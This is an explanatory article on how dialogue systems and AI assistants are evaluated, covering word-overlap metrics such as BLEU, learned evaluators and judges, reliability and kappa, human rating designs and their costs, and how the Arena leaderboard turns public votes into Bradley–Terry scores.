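# Learned evaluators as proxies for human judgement of dialogue systems

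## What makes a dialogue system hard to score?

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people in natural language. Examples include early chatbots, which answered from scripts, and today's AI assistants, which compose each reply with a large language model. Developers need to know whether a new version of a system converses better than the last one, and researchers need to know which of two systems is better. The direct way to find out is to ask raters, people who score or compare replies or whole conversations. But raters are slow and expensive, and a team may change its system many times in a week. Developers and researchers therefore look for a faster and cheaper substitute, either a fixed formula or a learned evaluator, which is any trained model that takes a rater's place.

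A dialogue system is easy to score when it has a definite task. A program that books restaurant tables either books the right table or doesn't, so its developers can count the successes. Small talk has no such result to check, and neither does much of what people ask of an assistant.

### One message, many good replies

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which someone asks John what he wants to do tonight, and John suggests a movie. The recorded human reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A dialogue system replies, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" Both replies are acceptable, yet they share no words and mean nearly opposite things, and it is easy to think of a dozen others that would work as well.

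Researchers had been scoring such replies with word-overlap metrics, formulas from machine translation and summarisation that compare a system's reply with a human reply to the same context, called the reference. The best known, BLEU, calculates what share of the runs of consecutive words in the system's reply also occur in the reference, separately for runs of one, two, three and four words. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the reply is too short. METEOR also gives credit for synonyms, and ROUGE (in the version used here) finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. Overlap is a reasonable measure in translation, where the source sentence determines most of the content of a good output, but not in conversation, where the remark about the Turing film gets a BLEU score of 0.

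Liu and colleagues measured how closely these formulas track human opinion. They took conversations from Twitter, mostly chit-chat, and from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, where people help one another with an operating system. For each of 20 contexts from each source, they gathered five replies: one drawn at random from elsewhere in the data, one that a person wrote for that context, and three from dialogue systems. Two of the systems retrieved existing utterances, and the third composed its own. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how well each reply suited its context, from 1 to 5. The researchers then dropped two volunteers whose ratings agreed too little with everyone else's.

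On Twitter, the best formula was BLEU limited to runs of at most two words. Its rank correlation with the volunteers' ratings was 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. ROUGE's was 0.12. On Ubuntu, no formula had a correlation distinguishable from zero. Bad ratings do not explain these low correlations, because when Liu and colleagues split the volunteers at random into two groups, the two groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95.

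Even the 0.36 partly reflects punctuation and common function words, which hardly change what a reply means. It fell to 0.20 once the researchers removed them. BLEU and METEOR also gave lower scores to replies whose length differed a lot from the reference, while the volunteers rated those replies about the same as the others. Formulas that compare word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are close together for words used in similar ways, did no better than BLEU. They gave a high score to "i'm just so happy for you" as a reply to someone who had just written that they had never felt sadder.

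The experiment was small, and it gave BLEU only one reference per context. Galley, Brockett and colleagues (2015), in *deltaBLEU*, had already tried to supply more. Recorded conversations contain one reply per message, so they searched 29 million Twitter exchanges for replies to similar messages and asked crowd workers to rate how well each would fit. Their formula weights every match by the rating of the best reference in which it occurs, on a scale from −1 to +1, so sharing words with a bad reply can lower the score. Over blocks of 100 replies, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.26 for BLEU with a single reference, 0.34 for BLEU with several highly rated ones, and 0.48 for the weighted formula with all of them. This improvement required a round of human rating, which would have to be repeated for every new test set.

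Language models have since made references easy to produce. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested BLEU on about 900 requests, each with two replies and a user's judgement of which was better, using references written by strong models. With five such references, BLEU picked the user's choice 74.2% of the time, compared with roughly 76% to 78% for two reward models trained on large sets of human preferences and 65.1% for a rule that always chose the longer reply. With one reference from a weak model, BLEU did worse than the length rule. It also did poorly on mathematics, where correct answers can be written in quite different ways. The verdict of 2016 therefore does not hold for every use of BLEU. But these users were giving instructions, and a good answer often had to contain a particular fact or follow a particular format. A chat about tonight's plans has far fewer such requirements.

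### What it means to agree with raters

Educational testing has long had to ask whether a score means what people take it to mean, and Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, carry its vocabulary over to generated text. An observed score $X$ is a true score $T$ plus an error $E$. Where the error is random, it averages out over repeated measurements. Reliability is the share of the variance (Var, a measure of spread) in observed scores that comes from true differences between systems:

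$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(T) + \operatorname{Var}(E)}$$

A repeatable score can still lack validity, meaning that it does not measure the quality it is supposed to measure. Systematic errors, such as consistently scoring long replies higher, reduce validity, and repeating the measurement does not remove them. A judge is a general language model prompted to score or compare replies. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gives the extreme case of a judge that always picks whichever reply comes first, which makes its verdicts perfectly repeatable but worthless.

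In Liu and colleagues' data, one word-vector formula gave one dialogue system an average of 0.58 on Ubuntu and another 0.13, each with a margin of error of 0.003. But the formula's scores had no detectable relation to the volunteers' ratings of Ubuntu replies, so the large gap is not good evidence that the first system was better.

Benchmarks outside dialogue often lack evidence of validity too. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

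The usual evidence for a learned evaluator is its correlation with human ratings, but noise in either set of scores limits that correlation. It cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two sets' reliabilities. If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.5, even a perfectly repeatable evaluator can reach only about 0.71. A low correlation may therefore reflect unreliable ratings. It may also arise because the raters and the metric are measuring different aspects of quality, as the *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) points out.

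Where the verdicts are categories, such as "first reply better" or "second reply better", researchers count agreements instead, and then have to allow for luck. Two people who each toss a coin over every reply will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement, and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. If raters agree 75% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, kappa is 0.5.

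Correcting for chance agreement can lower scores considerably. Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges with human verdicts on MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired replies, and found that judges with about 85% raw agreement had kappas of only about 0.5. Some of that drop probably comes from ties, which the raw figure leaves out; with two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Kappa can also be too harsh. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains that it can be low despite high agreement when one category dominates. If two raters each call 95% of replies acceptable and agree on 92% of all replies, their kappa is 0.16, although they may simply both have noticed that nearly all the replies were fine.

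### Single replies and whole systems

An evaluator that scores individual replies poorly can still be good at ranking the systems that wrote them. Reply-level correlation measures how closely the evaluator's scores track human scores across single replies. System-level correlation measures how closely its average score for each system tracks the human average. The invented example below has four systems and four replies from each, all scored from 1 to 5.

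| System | Raters' scores | Evaluator's scores, same replies | Raters' average | Evaluator's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 1, 3 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| B | 1, 4, 1, 4 | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| C | 1, 5, 1, 5 | 2, 2, 5, 5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| D | 2, 5, 2, 5 | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

Within each system, the evaluator's scores are unrelated to the raters'. For example, it gives a 5 to system C's third reply, which the raters thought dreadful. Across all 16 replies the correlation is 0.16, but the averages put the four systems in the right order, with a system-level correlation of 1. The evaluator's mistakes on single replies do not favour any system, so they cancel out in each system's average. A developer could use this evaluator to decide which system to release, but not to filter out bad replies before users see them.

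Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found one case of the same pattern in real data and one case where it failed. They had five judges pick the better of two replies in 4,000 pairwise comparisons from a public voting site, with replies from nine systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed weakly with the users' votes (kappa 0.27), yet its ranking of the systems had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the users' ranking. Some of the disagreement must be noise in the votes, since each comparison had only one. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a rank correlation of 0.22. It favoured Anthropic's systems much more than the voters did, and averaging over more replies does not remove that kind of error.

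A metric's reply-level correlation with human judgement is a poor guide to its system-level correlation. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (2021) reports both for many metrics. BLEU's reply-level rank correlation was 0.30 both on a set of conversations about interesting facts and on a set from Twitter. At system level, it was 0.90 on the facts set and 0.05 on the Twitter set. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) similarly finds that evaluators built on language models that do well on single items do not always rank systems well.

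System-level correlations also need care because they rest on very few data points. Four systems have only 24 possible orders, so random scores would produce the right one about once in 24 tries. With two systems, the correlation can only be 1 or −1. Two test sets in the 2021 comparison had only two systems, and METEOR's correlation was −1 on one and 1 on the other, which is very little evidence of how well it works.

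Averaging does not generally make word overlap a reliable measure either. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) collected human ratings of dialogue systems in two rounds, which had a correlation of 0.97 with each other, but found no word-overlap metric that correlated strongly with the ratings.

### Three ways out

Liu and colleagues suggested replacing the formulas with a model trained on ratings like those of their volunteers, or with one trained to tell human replies from a system's. They added that learning to assess replies might be no easier than learning to write them, in which case researchers would always need human raters as well.

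In *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, Kannan and Vinyals (2017) set out three ways to evaluate dialogue systems. People could rate every published system consistently. Researchers could collect human ratings for a large set of dialogues once, then train a critic on them to score every later system. Or each research group could train a discriminator and share it, so that any new system could be tested against a variety of them. A critic learns to output the score or preference a rater would give, a judge gets its instructions from a prompt, and a discriminator learns only to tell a system's replies from human ones.

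Kannan and Vinyals considered rating by people ideal, but slow and "prohibitively expensive". Privacy can also rule it out. Their experiment used Smart Reply, a Google feature that suggests short replies to emails, and nobody at the company was allowed to read the emails.

A critic would save the labour of collecting human ratings after the first round. Kannan and Vinyals expected it to do badly "off-policy", that is, on systems whose replies were not in its training data. They also expected overfitting. Researchers who tuned their systems to the critic would naturally find its weaknesses, and scores would rise without the conversations improving. These were predictions, as the note contains no experiment with a critic.

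Kannan and Vinyals had tried the discriminator, which they considered the simplest option. It needs no ratings, since recorded replies are already known to be human and the system can generate as many non-human ones as needed. But it measures resemblance to human replies, and people write plenty of dull or unhelpful ones. Kannan and Vinyals had no evidence that a system better at fooling the discriminator would also do better with raters, and they saw one sign that it might not. Replies are harder to tell from human ones when the system draws its words at random according to their probabilities, but human observers tended to prefer the replies it produced when it did some searching for the most probable one.

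## How do people rate dialogue systems, and how reliable are the ratings?

The ratings a dialogue system receives can depend on how researchers collect them. Researchers have to decide who the raters will be, whether they will hold a conversation or read a finished one, whether they will score each turn (a single message from the system) or the whole conversation, and whether they will give numbers or pick the better of two systems.

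### The design choices

In the simplest design, raters see a message and a reply, as Liu and colleagues' volunteers did. Every system answers the same messages, so the results are easy to compare. But some faults, such as repetition and contradiction, only appear over several turns. *Item Response Theory for Efficient Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Sedoc and Ungar, 2020) cites a correlation of 0.6 between ratings of single replies and ratings of whole conversations, so single-reply ratings are only a rough guide to how people rate whole conversations.

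Raters can instead read finished conversations. Researchers can reuse an old system's transcripts when they compare it with a new one. Some researchers have a system chat with a copy of itself, which saves the cost of a human partner but loses the human questions that might expose a weakness.

Raters who talk to a system themselves have a better sense of what that is like. But each conversation is different, so one system may get easier questions than another. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) avoided this by sending each of a rater's messages to two systems at once and showing the replies side by side.

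Scoring each turn shows where a conversation went wrong and yields several ratings per conversation. One score at the end can reflect things that aren't visible in any single turn, but it depends on what the rater remembers.

Numerical scores depend partly on how strict each rater is. *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) compared four ways of collecting ratings, using 50 Reddit conversations, each with replies from three dialogue systems and one from a person. For each method, 40 crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) rated the replies for readability and coherence. One group chose a score from 1 to 6 on a Likert scale. Another could give any number from 0 to 999, knowing that the human reply counted as 100. A third did the same, except that a formula set the value of the human reply. The last group ranked the replies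 from best to worst.

Santhanam and Shaikh measured agreement between raters with the intraclass correlation, an estimate of reliability. For readability, it was 0.59 on the Likert scale, 0.75 for ranking, 0.83 with the calculated reference value and 0.95 with the fixed one. The gaps were smaller for coherence, from 0.77 on the Likert scale to 0.92 with the fixed value. The Likert scale's figure for readability was low partly because some raters were consistently stricter than others. It rose to 0.75 in a version of the measure that ignores constant differences between raters.

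The reference value may have caused some of this agreement, because people who see the number 100 tend to give scores near it, a bias called anchoring. Raters with a reference value also separated readability from coherence much less. Their scores for the two qualities had correlations of 0.79 and 0.77, compared with 0.1 on the Likert scale, so they may have been agreeing about a general impression.

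In pairwise comparison, raters choose the better of two outputs instead of scoring each one. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, used a language model to produce three versions of the work for each of 30 legal tasks, with instructions designed to make one version better than the next. Practising lawyers then compared the versions in pairs and also scored them against a rubric, a checklist of points to award or subtract. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for the comparisons and 0.15 for the rubric scores. Comparing also took less than half as long as scoring.

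But a comparison only works if raters can see a difference. In a pilot study for Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen's *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), raters could tell whether a reply was reasonable, but struggled to decide consistently which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable. The researchers switched to a yes-or-no question. Systems also rarely have a chance to behave unethically in an ordinary chat. In Petrova and colleagues' study, raters declared a tie in 10% of comparisons when naming an overall winner, and in 65% when asked about trust, ethics and safety.

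Crowdworkers are easy to hire as raters, and other researchers can repeat a study that uses them. Experts agree with one another more, according to *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), but are harder to recruit. It is also hard to tell who is an expert. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" in a text meant one person or several. Crowdworkers who had declared expertise in English got 68.5% right, compared with 69.0% for those who hadn't. Local students with relevant training got 80.8% right.

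### Five methods on the same systems

Smith and colleagues compared several of these choices. Crowdworkers chatted with a dialogue system while playing a character described in two sentences. Each conversation opened with "Hi!" and ran to six messages from each side. Raters chose which system they would prefer to talk to for a long time, which was more human, and which was more interesting.

In two of the five methods, crowdworkers rated one system at a time. They marked each reply as it came, then scored the whole conversation from 1 to 5. In the third method, the crowdworker chose between replies from two systems at every turn, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. In the last two, raters read a pair of finished conversations and chose the better speaker. The conversations were between a person and a system in one method, and between two copies of the same system (self-chat)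 in the other.

The systems were four versions of BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook. The full version had 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and had to write at least 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per reply. Smith and colleagues compared it with a version that had no minimum length, a version with 90 million parameters, and a version trained on Reddit but not fine-tuned (trained further) on conversations.

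The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the full version won. Each cell lists the figures for preference, humanness and interest, in that order.

| Full version against | Choosing at each turn | Choosing between chats with people | Choosing between self-chats | Marking each turn of one system | Scoring one whole chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum length | 74, 79, 84 | 77, 77, 85 | 82, 83, 73 | 55, 52, 60 | 58, 59, 65 |
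| Smaller model | 49, 54, 55 | 56, 61, 59 | 55, 55, 57 | 59, 52, 55 | 60, 66, 64 |
| No fine-tuning | 93, 93, 85 | 70, 54, 59 | 66, 61, 64 | 64, 62, 60 | 71, 73, 70 |

Smith and colleagues expected the full version to be the best, so they took a higher win rate for it as a sign of a more sensitive method. No method was the most sensitive in every comparison. Raters noticed longer replies much more when they saw two systems side by side than when they saw one. The version without fine-tuning often gave replies that made little sense in context. Smith and colleagues suggest that people notice this at once during a conversation, especially with a sensible alternative next to it, but can overlook it when reading a transcript. The large and small models differed only slightly, so scores for whole conversations distinguished them a little better than the other methods did.

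Some of the differences in the table come from how the results were calculated. For the methods that rate each turn, Smith and colleagues left out the opening turns, which were mostly greetings, and counted conversations won instead of single turns. If turns are counted instead, the 93% preference over the version without fine-tuning falls to 82%, which is still the highest figure in its row. The greetings also affected the ratings. On the first turn, raters preferred the full version to the smaller one only 26% of the time, perhaps because the full version was less likely to say hello.

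The pairwise methods took about six hours of crowdworkers' time for each pair of systems and each question, or over 50 hours for three pairs and three questions. Rating one system at a time covered all three questions in 4.39 hours per system, or about 18 hours for the four systems. But these ratings were less stable and shifted from day to day with the pool of crowdworkers, so Smith and colleagues had to test all four systems at the same time. When they split the data into blocks of 45 minutes' work, the standard deviation of win rates between blocks was 14 to 16 percentage points for end-of-conversation scores, compared with 6 to 9 for self-chat comparisons. The end-of-conversation scores also depended more on later turns than on earlier ones, which suggests that raters gave extra weight to what they had just read.

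Mixing turn-by-turn choices with self-chat comparisons kept most of the sensitivity to length, but the fine-tuned model won only 65% to 69% of the time against the version without fine-tuning.

These results come from three pairs of related chatbots, and Smith and colleagues call for tests on many more. They also judge rating methods by sensitivity, which means assuming that crowdworkers prefer the better chatbot. If crowdworkers just like long replies, a method that makes length conspicuous will look sensitive whether or not the longer replies are better.

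### Ratings by users

The people who use a system can also rate it. In the Alexa Prize, a university competition that Amazon ran in 2017, owners of Amazon's voice assistant could ask to chat with a randomly chosen competing system. Afterwards they gave 1 to 5 stars in answer to the question "how do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues report more than a million conversations and hundreds of thousands of ratings in *On Evaluating and Comparing Conversational Agents*.

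These raters had chosen to talk to the system and were not paid, so they had less reason to be polite. But their ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.5 on a five-point scale. The average also depended on who was rating and what they were asked to consider. It was 3 for all users, 2.8 for those who had talked to the same system at least twice, and 2.4 for a group of more than 2,000 users whom Amazon had recruited to judge how engaging the conversations were. In five smaller studies, people often gave several systems the same star rating even though they had a clear order of preference among them.

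### What a reliable answer costs

Suppose that raters compare two systems and that the better one really wins 55% of the time. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, and want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). The number of comparisons they need is about

$$n = \frac{(1.960 + 0.842)^2 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} \approx 785$$

The values 1.960 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% significance level and the 80% power. The 0.25 is the variance of a single fifty-fifty choice, and the 0.05 is the difference between 55% and 50%. Because that difference is squared, small differences take many more comparisons to detect. A win rate of 60% takes about 196 comparisons, and one of 52% takes about 4,900. Smith and colleagues collected an average of 324 ratings for each pair and question when raters compared whole conversations.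 That is more than enough to detect a win rate of 77%, but too few to detect the 55% to 57% found when the large and small models were compared using self-chats.

If star ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, detecting a difference of 0.1 stars between two systems takes about 3,500 ratings of each.

Santhanam and Shaikh hired their raters through Mechanical Turk, as did Sedoc and Ungar. Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026). Another marketplace, Prolific, is still open. Prolific recommends paying at least $12 an hour and adds a fee of one third for universities and non-profits and about 43% for companies (*What is your pricing?*). Petrova and colleagues' raters typically took 15 minutes to hold a conversation and judge it. At these rates, 785 comparisons would cost a university $3,140,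 or $4 each, and a company about $3,360.

Having people read finished conversations costs much less than having them chat with the systems. Smith and colleagues' figures work out at 67 seconds for each comparison of finished conversations. At that speed, a comparison costs a university about $0.30, and 785 cost about $240, not counting the cost of producing the conversations. The 12 computer scientists who rated dialogues for *F-Actor* (2026) worked at a similar speed, taking 56 minutes on average to rate 60 dialogues.

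A set of $k$ systems forms $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so the number of ratings needed to compare every pair grows roughly with the square of the number of systems.

| Systems | Pairs | Comparisons | Cost if raters read | Cost if raters chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 785 | $240 | $3,140 |
| 5 | 10 | 7,850 | $2,400 | $31,400 |
| 10 | 45 | 35,325 | $10,600 | $141,300 |
| 28 | 378 | 296,730 | $89,000 | $1,187,000 |

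Petrova and colleagues ranked 28 systems for far less than the last figure. Their 23,404 raters would have earned about £53,000 in total for one session each at £9 an hour. An algorithm selected the pairs of systems whose outcome was most uncertain, and a statistical model then estimated every system's strength from all the comparisons. The saving left many of the lower-ranked systems statistically indistinguishable.

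Several things raise the number of comparisons needed above these figures. Ties don't help to show which system is better, so at a tie rate of 65% it takes about 2,240 comparisons to get 785 decisions. Choices made by one person in one conversation are also not independent. If six such choices have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, they are worth only three independent ones, and the study needs twice as many. Comparing every pair of ten systems takes 45 tests, of which about two would show a difference by chance even if all the systems were equally good. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by 45 guards against this, but raises the number of comparisons per pair to about 1,680.

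Experts cost more. Yang and colleagues value their lawyers' time at $48,500 for 3,069 judgements, or about $16 each.

Many research groups could afford a single comparison between two systems, so Kannan and Vinyals's phrase "prohibitively expensive" is too strong for that case. It is closer to the truth for a team that wants to test a new version every week, which would cost about $163,000 a year if people compare the versions by chatting with them, or for a field that wants to keep dozens of systems in one ranking.

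### Do the ratings measure quality?

Adding raters reduces random error but not biases the raters share. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, looked for such biases in ratings of news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models. One group of crowdworkers marked the errors in each text, and another scored its overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most, and much more than factual errors did.

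Hosking and colleagues then gave the models hidden instructions to write either with authority or with caution, and checked a sample of the texts for errors themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the writing was assertive. They reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without special instructions, whereas the researchers found fewer. Texts that seemed more assertive tended to get higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, since good answers may also sound more confident. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased.

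Carelessness does not explain the missed errors. Hosking and colleagues included texts that answered a different request, and the crowdworkers correctly rated these lower over 97% of the time. But the crowdworkers also rated these texts as less factual, although answering the wrong request doesn't make a text false. A poor first impression probably influenced their other ratings.

Crowdworkers can agree well with one another while hardly agreeing with experts. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared both groups' ratings of summaries. Each crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other crowdworkers' scores, but the crowd's overall scores correlated at only 0.068 with the experts'. The length of the summaries doesn't explain the gap, because it had almost no relation to the crowd's ratings. If the experts were right about quality,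 the crowd's scores were fairly reliable but had almost no validity as a measure of it.

More recent evidence on style is mixed. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured which traits went with winning votes on the public site Chatbot Arena. Structured formatting (0.17) and length (0.16) were more strongly associated with winning than factual correctness (0.11), and confident statements were almost as strongly associated with it as correctness was (0.10). Admitting uncertainty was associated with losing. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people judged chatbot answers with signs of high or low confidence, then learned which answers were correct. Their trust fell further after high-confidence answers, but the difference was small (0.57 points against 0.41). *Mind the Style* (2026) found no significant difference between a friendly chatbot and a direct one in perceived naturalness, helpfulness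 or preference, but a friendly tone, unlike a confident one, gives a rater no particular reason to believe a false statement.

Raters can't spot a factual error unless they know the subject or look it up, and someone paid $12 an hour for one-minute tasks has little reason to look it up. Ratings are therefore better evidence of qualities people can judge just by reading a reply, such as whether it makes sense or is pleasant, than of whether it is true.

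### Disagreement between raters

Raters of dialogue often disagree. Subasic and colleagues had five people rate each of about 30,000 replies, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of them. The average kappa was 0.33. Sedoc and Ungar's raters had kappas from 0.2 to 0.54, depending on how vague the message was and how similar the two systems were. So a low kappa can simply mean that a study compared systems of nearly equal quality.

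Raters can also disagree because they have different personal standards. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), raters judged whether messages in simulated conversations sounded natural. Agreement between them was very low (kappa = 0.057), even though the majority found 82% of the messages natural. Kappa tends to be low when one verdict is so common, but the raters did differ: one called only 12% of messages natural, and another called all of them natural.

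Some of these differences would remain however carefully people worked, because two people can reasonably want different things from a chatbot that listens to their troubles. The expert panel in *GrowLoop* (2026) was unanimous about only half of a chatbot's replies. The experts disagreed about tone, length, what the user was feeling, and whether to offer advice.

Such preferences can also vary between demographic groups. Petrova and colleagues recruited raters by age, ethnicity and political affiliation in the United States and Britain. A system's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. An average over all ages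 describes neither group's preferences well, and a study that recruits mostly young people will favour the systems they like.

Some disagreement is less meaningful. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) studied crowdworkers who sorted texts into categories, and measured their disagreement as the chance that two randomly chosen verdicts on a text would differ. This chance averaged 0.37 for texts on which other human raters had disagreed, which fits the idea that ambiguous texts divide people. But it was still 0.27 for texts on which the other raters had been unanimous, so much of the crowd's disagreement had little to do with whether the text was ambiguous.

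### Making ratings more reliable

Averaging over several raters removes much of the noise. If a single rater's scores have reliability $r$, the average of $k$ raters' scores has reliability

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With $r$ at 0.33, five raters together reach 0.71. This assumes that their errors are independent, so adding raters does not correct a bias they share, such as a liking for confident prose. Researchers can also add raters only for hard cases. For a set of conversations with recommendation systems, *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) asked three people about each item and added more only for the 8% of tasks on which the three did not reach agreement.

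Checks on the raters also help. Sedoc and Ungar removed about 7% of their ratings because the workers who gave them made choices with no detectable relation to anyone else's. This rule catches people who click at random, but could also exclude someone with unusual tastes. Testing raters on questions with obvious answers avoids this problem. Before raters could choose between replies turn by turn, Smith and colleagues made them pick the better reply in four pairs where one was clearly worse. They also limited how many conversations each person could rate.

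Some test messages reveal more than others. Sedoc and Ungar borrowed a method from educational testing, item response theory, which estimates how good the students are and how informative the questions are at the same time. In their version, the probability that system B gets at least a given score against system A on some message is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the difference in quality between the two systems, $b$ is how hard that score is to reach on this message, and $\alpha$ is how sharply the message separates better systems from worse ones. Researchers can drop messages with a low $\alpha$ and lose little statistical power. The best messages for comparing good systems differed from the best ones for comparing poor systems, so researchers need to revise a test set as systems improve.

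Researchers should also decide in advance how large a difference would matter to them and use that to calculate how many ratings they need, as *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup* proposes. They should also pay raters enough. Prolific warns that low pay attracts a narrower range of people, and cites research that puts the practical minimum at about $12.50 an hour for studies of up to 15 minutes and $16 an hour for half-hour studies.

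None of this guarantees that a person did the rating. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* cites a 2023 study by researchers in Switzerland in which up to 46% of workers on Mechanical Turk used AI models to complete their tasks. Test questions with obvious answers do little to detect this, because a chatbot can answer them too.

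## What do millions of public votes measure?

Kannan and Vinyals's ideal was for people to rate every published system in one consistent way. The closest to this is Arena, a public website where anyone can use AI systems for free and vote on their replies. The research organisation LMSYS launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it has since become a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. When Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) described the site in *Chatbot Arena*, it had collected about 240,000 votes. On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) reported 9,241,799 votes on 427 systems in its text ranking alone. It costs a university about $4 to have a paid rater chat with two systems and compare them, so that many votes would cost about $37 million.

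### From votes to scores

A visitor types a message, and the site shows replies from two systems, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can keep chatting with both before choosing a winner, declaring a tie or rejecting both. The site reveals the systems' names only after the vote, so, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out, voters can't judge a system by its reputation. Visitors can also compare two systems they choose by name, but according to Arena's *FAQ* those votes don't count towards the ranking.

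Ranking systems by their share of wins would reward those that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each system a strength, $\theta$, and assumes that the probability of system A beating system B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

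A computer finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. Arena then converts the strengths to scores, $R$, on a scale like the one for chess ratings:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

In the week to November 22, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking with 1,527 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 entered it in seventh place with 1,503, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings on a Chinese news site. The difference is 24 points, which gives

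$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-24/400}} \approx 0.534$$

Carbon should therefore win about 53% of votes between the two, counting each tie as half a win. Someone who tried both systems on 30 messages would prefer Carbon's reply about 16 times. Larger gaps convert to win rates as follows.

| Difference in points | Higher system's win rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 24 | 53.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
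| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

The model also compares systems that voters never saw side by side. If A beats B 60% of the time, its odds are 1.5 to 1. If B beats C equally often, the odds multiply to 2.25 to 1, and A should beat C 69% of the time. This only works if one number can describe a system's strength for everyone. If programmers prefer C and everyone else prefers A, the two scores will depend on how many programmers voted.

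Only differences between scores have meaning. Adding 100 points to every score would leave all the win rates the same, so the ranking can't show whether systems in general are improving, or whether either of two replies was good. Voters' standards have also risen over time, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, which tracked votes on systems that had not changed.

### How firm is first place?

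Most of the nine million votes concern older systems. Carbon's score rested on only 4,262 votes and had a margin of error of 10 points either way. Fable 5.2 had 5,216 votes and a margin of 9. If the two errors are independent, the true gap between them probably lies between about 11 and 37 points, which means Carbon would win roughly 52% to 55% of the time. So Carbon's lead over Fable 5.2 is probably real, though small. Its lead over second-placed Gemini 4 Argon was only 7 points. To detect a difference that small with 80% power, researchers would need about 19,000 direct comparisons between the two.

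Arena now publishes a "rank spread" beside each system's rank, showing the best and worst places that the margins of error allow. A system's best place is one more than the number of systems whose lowest plausible scores are above its highest. Its worst place is calculated the same way from the bottom of the ranking, using the systems whose highest plausible scores are below its lowest. By this method, Carbon was between first and about third, and Fable 5.2 was between third and fourteenth or lower.

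In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes would have to be removed from Arena to change its rankings. Testing every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two neighbouring systems, removed the votes that contributed most, and recalculated every score to check the result. In a set of 57,477 votes, removing two (0.003%) swapped first and second place.

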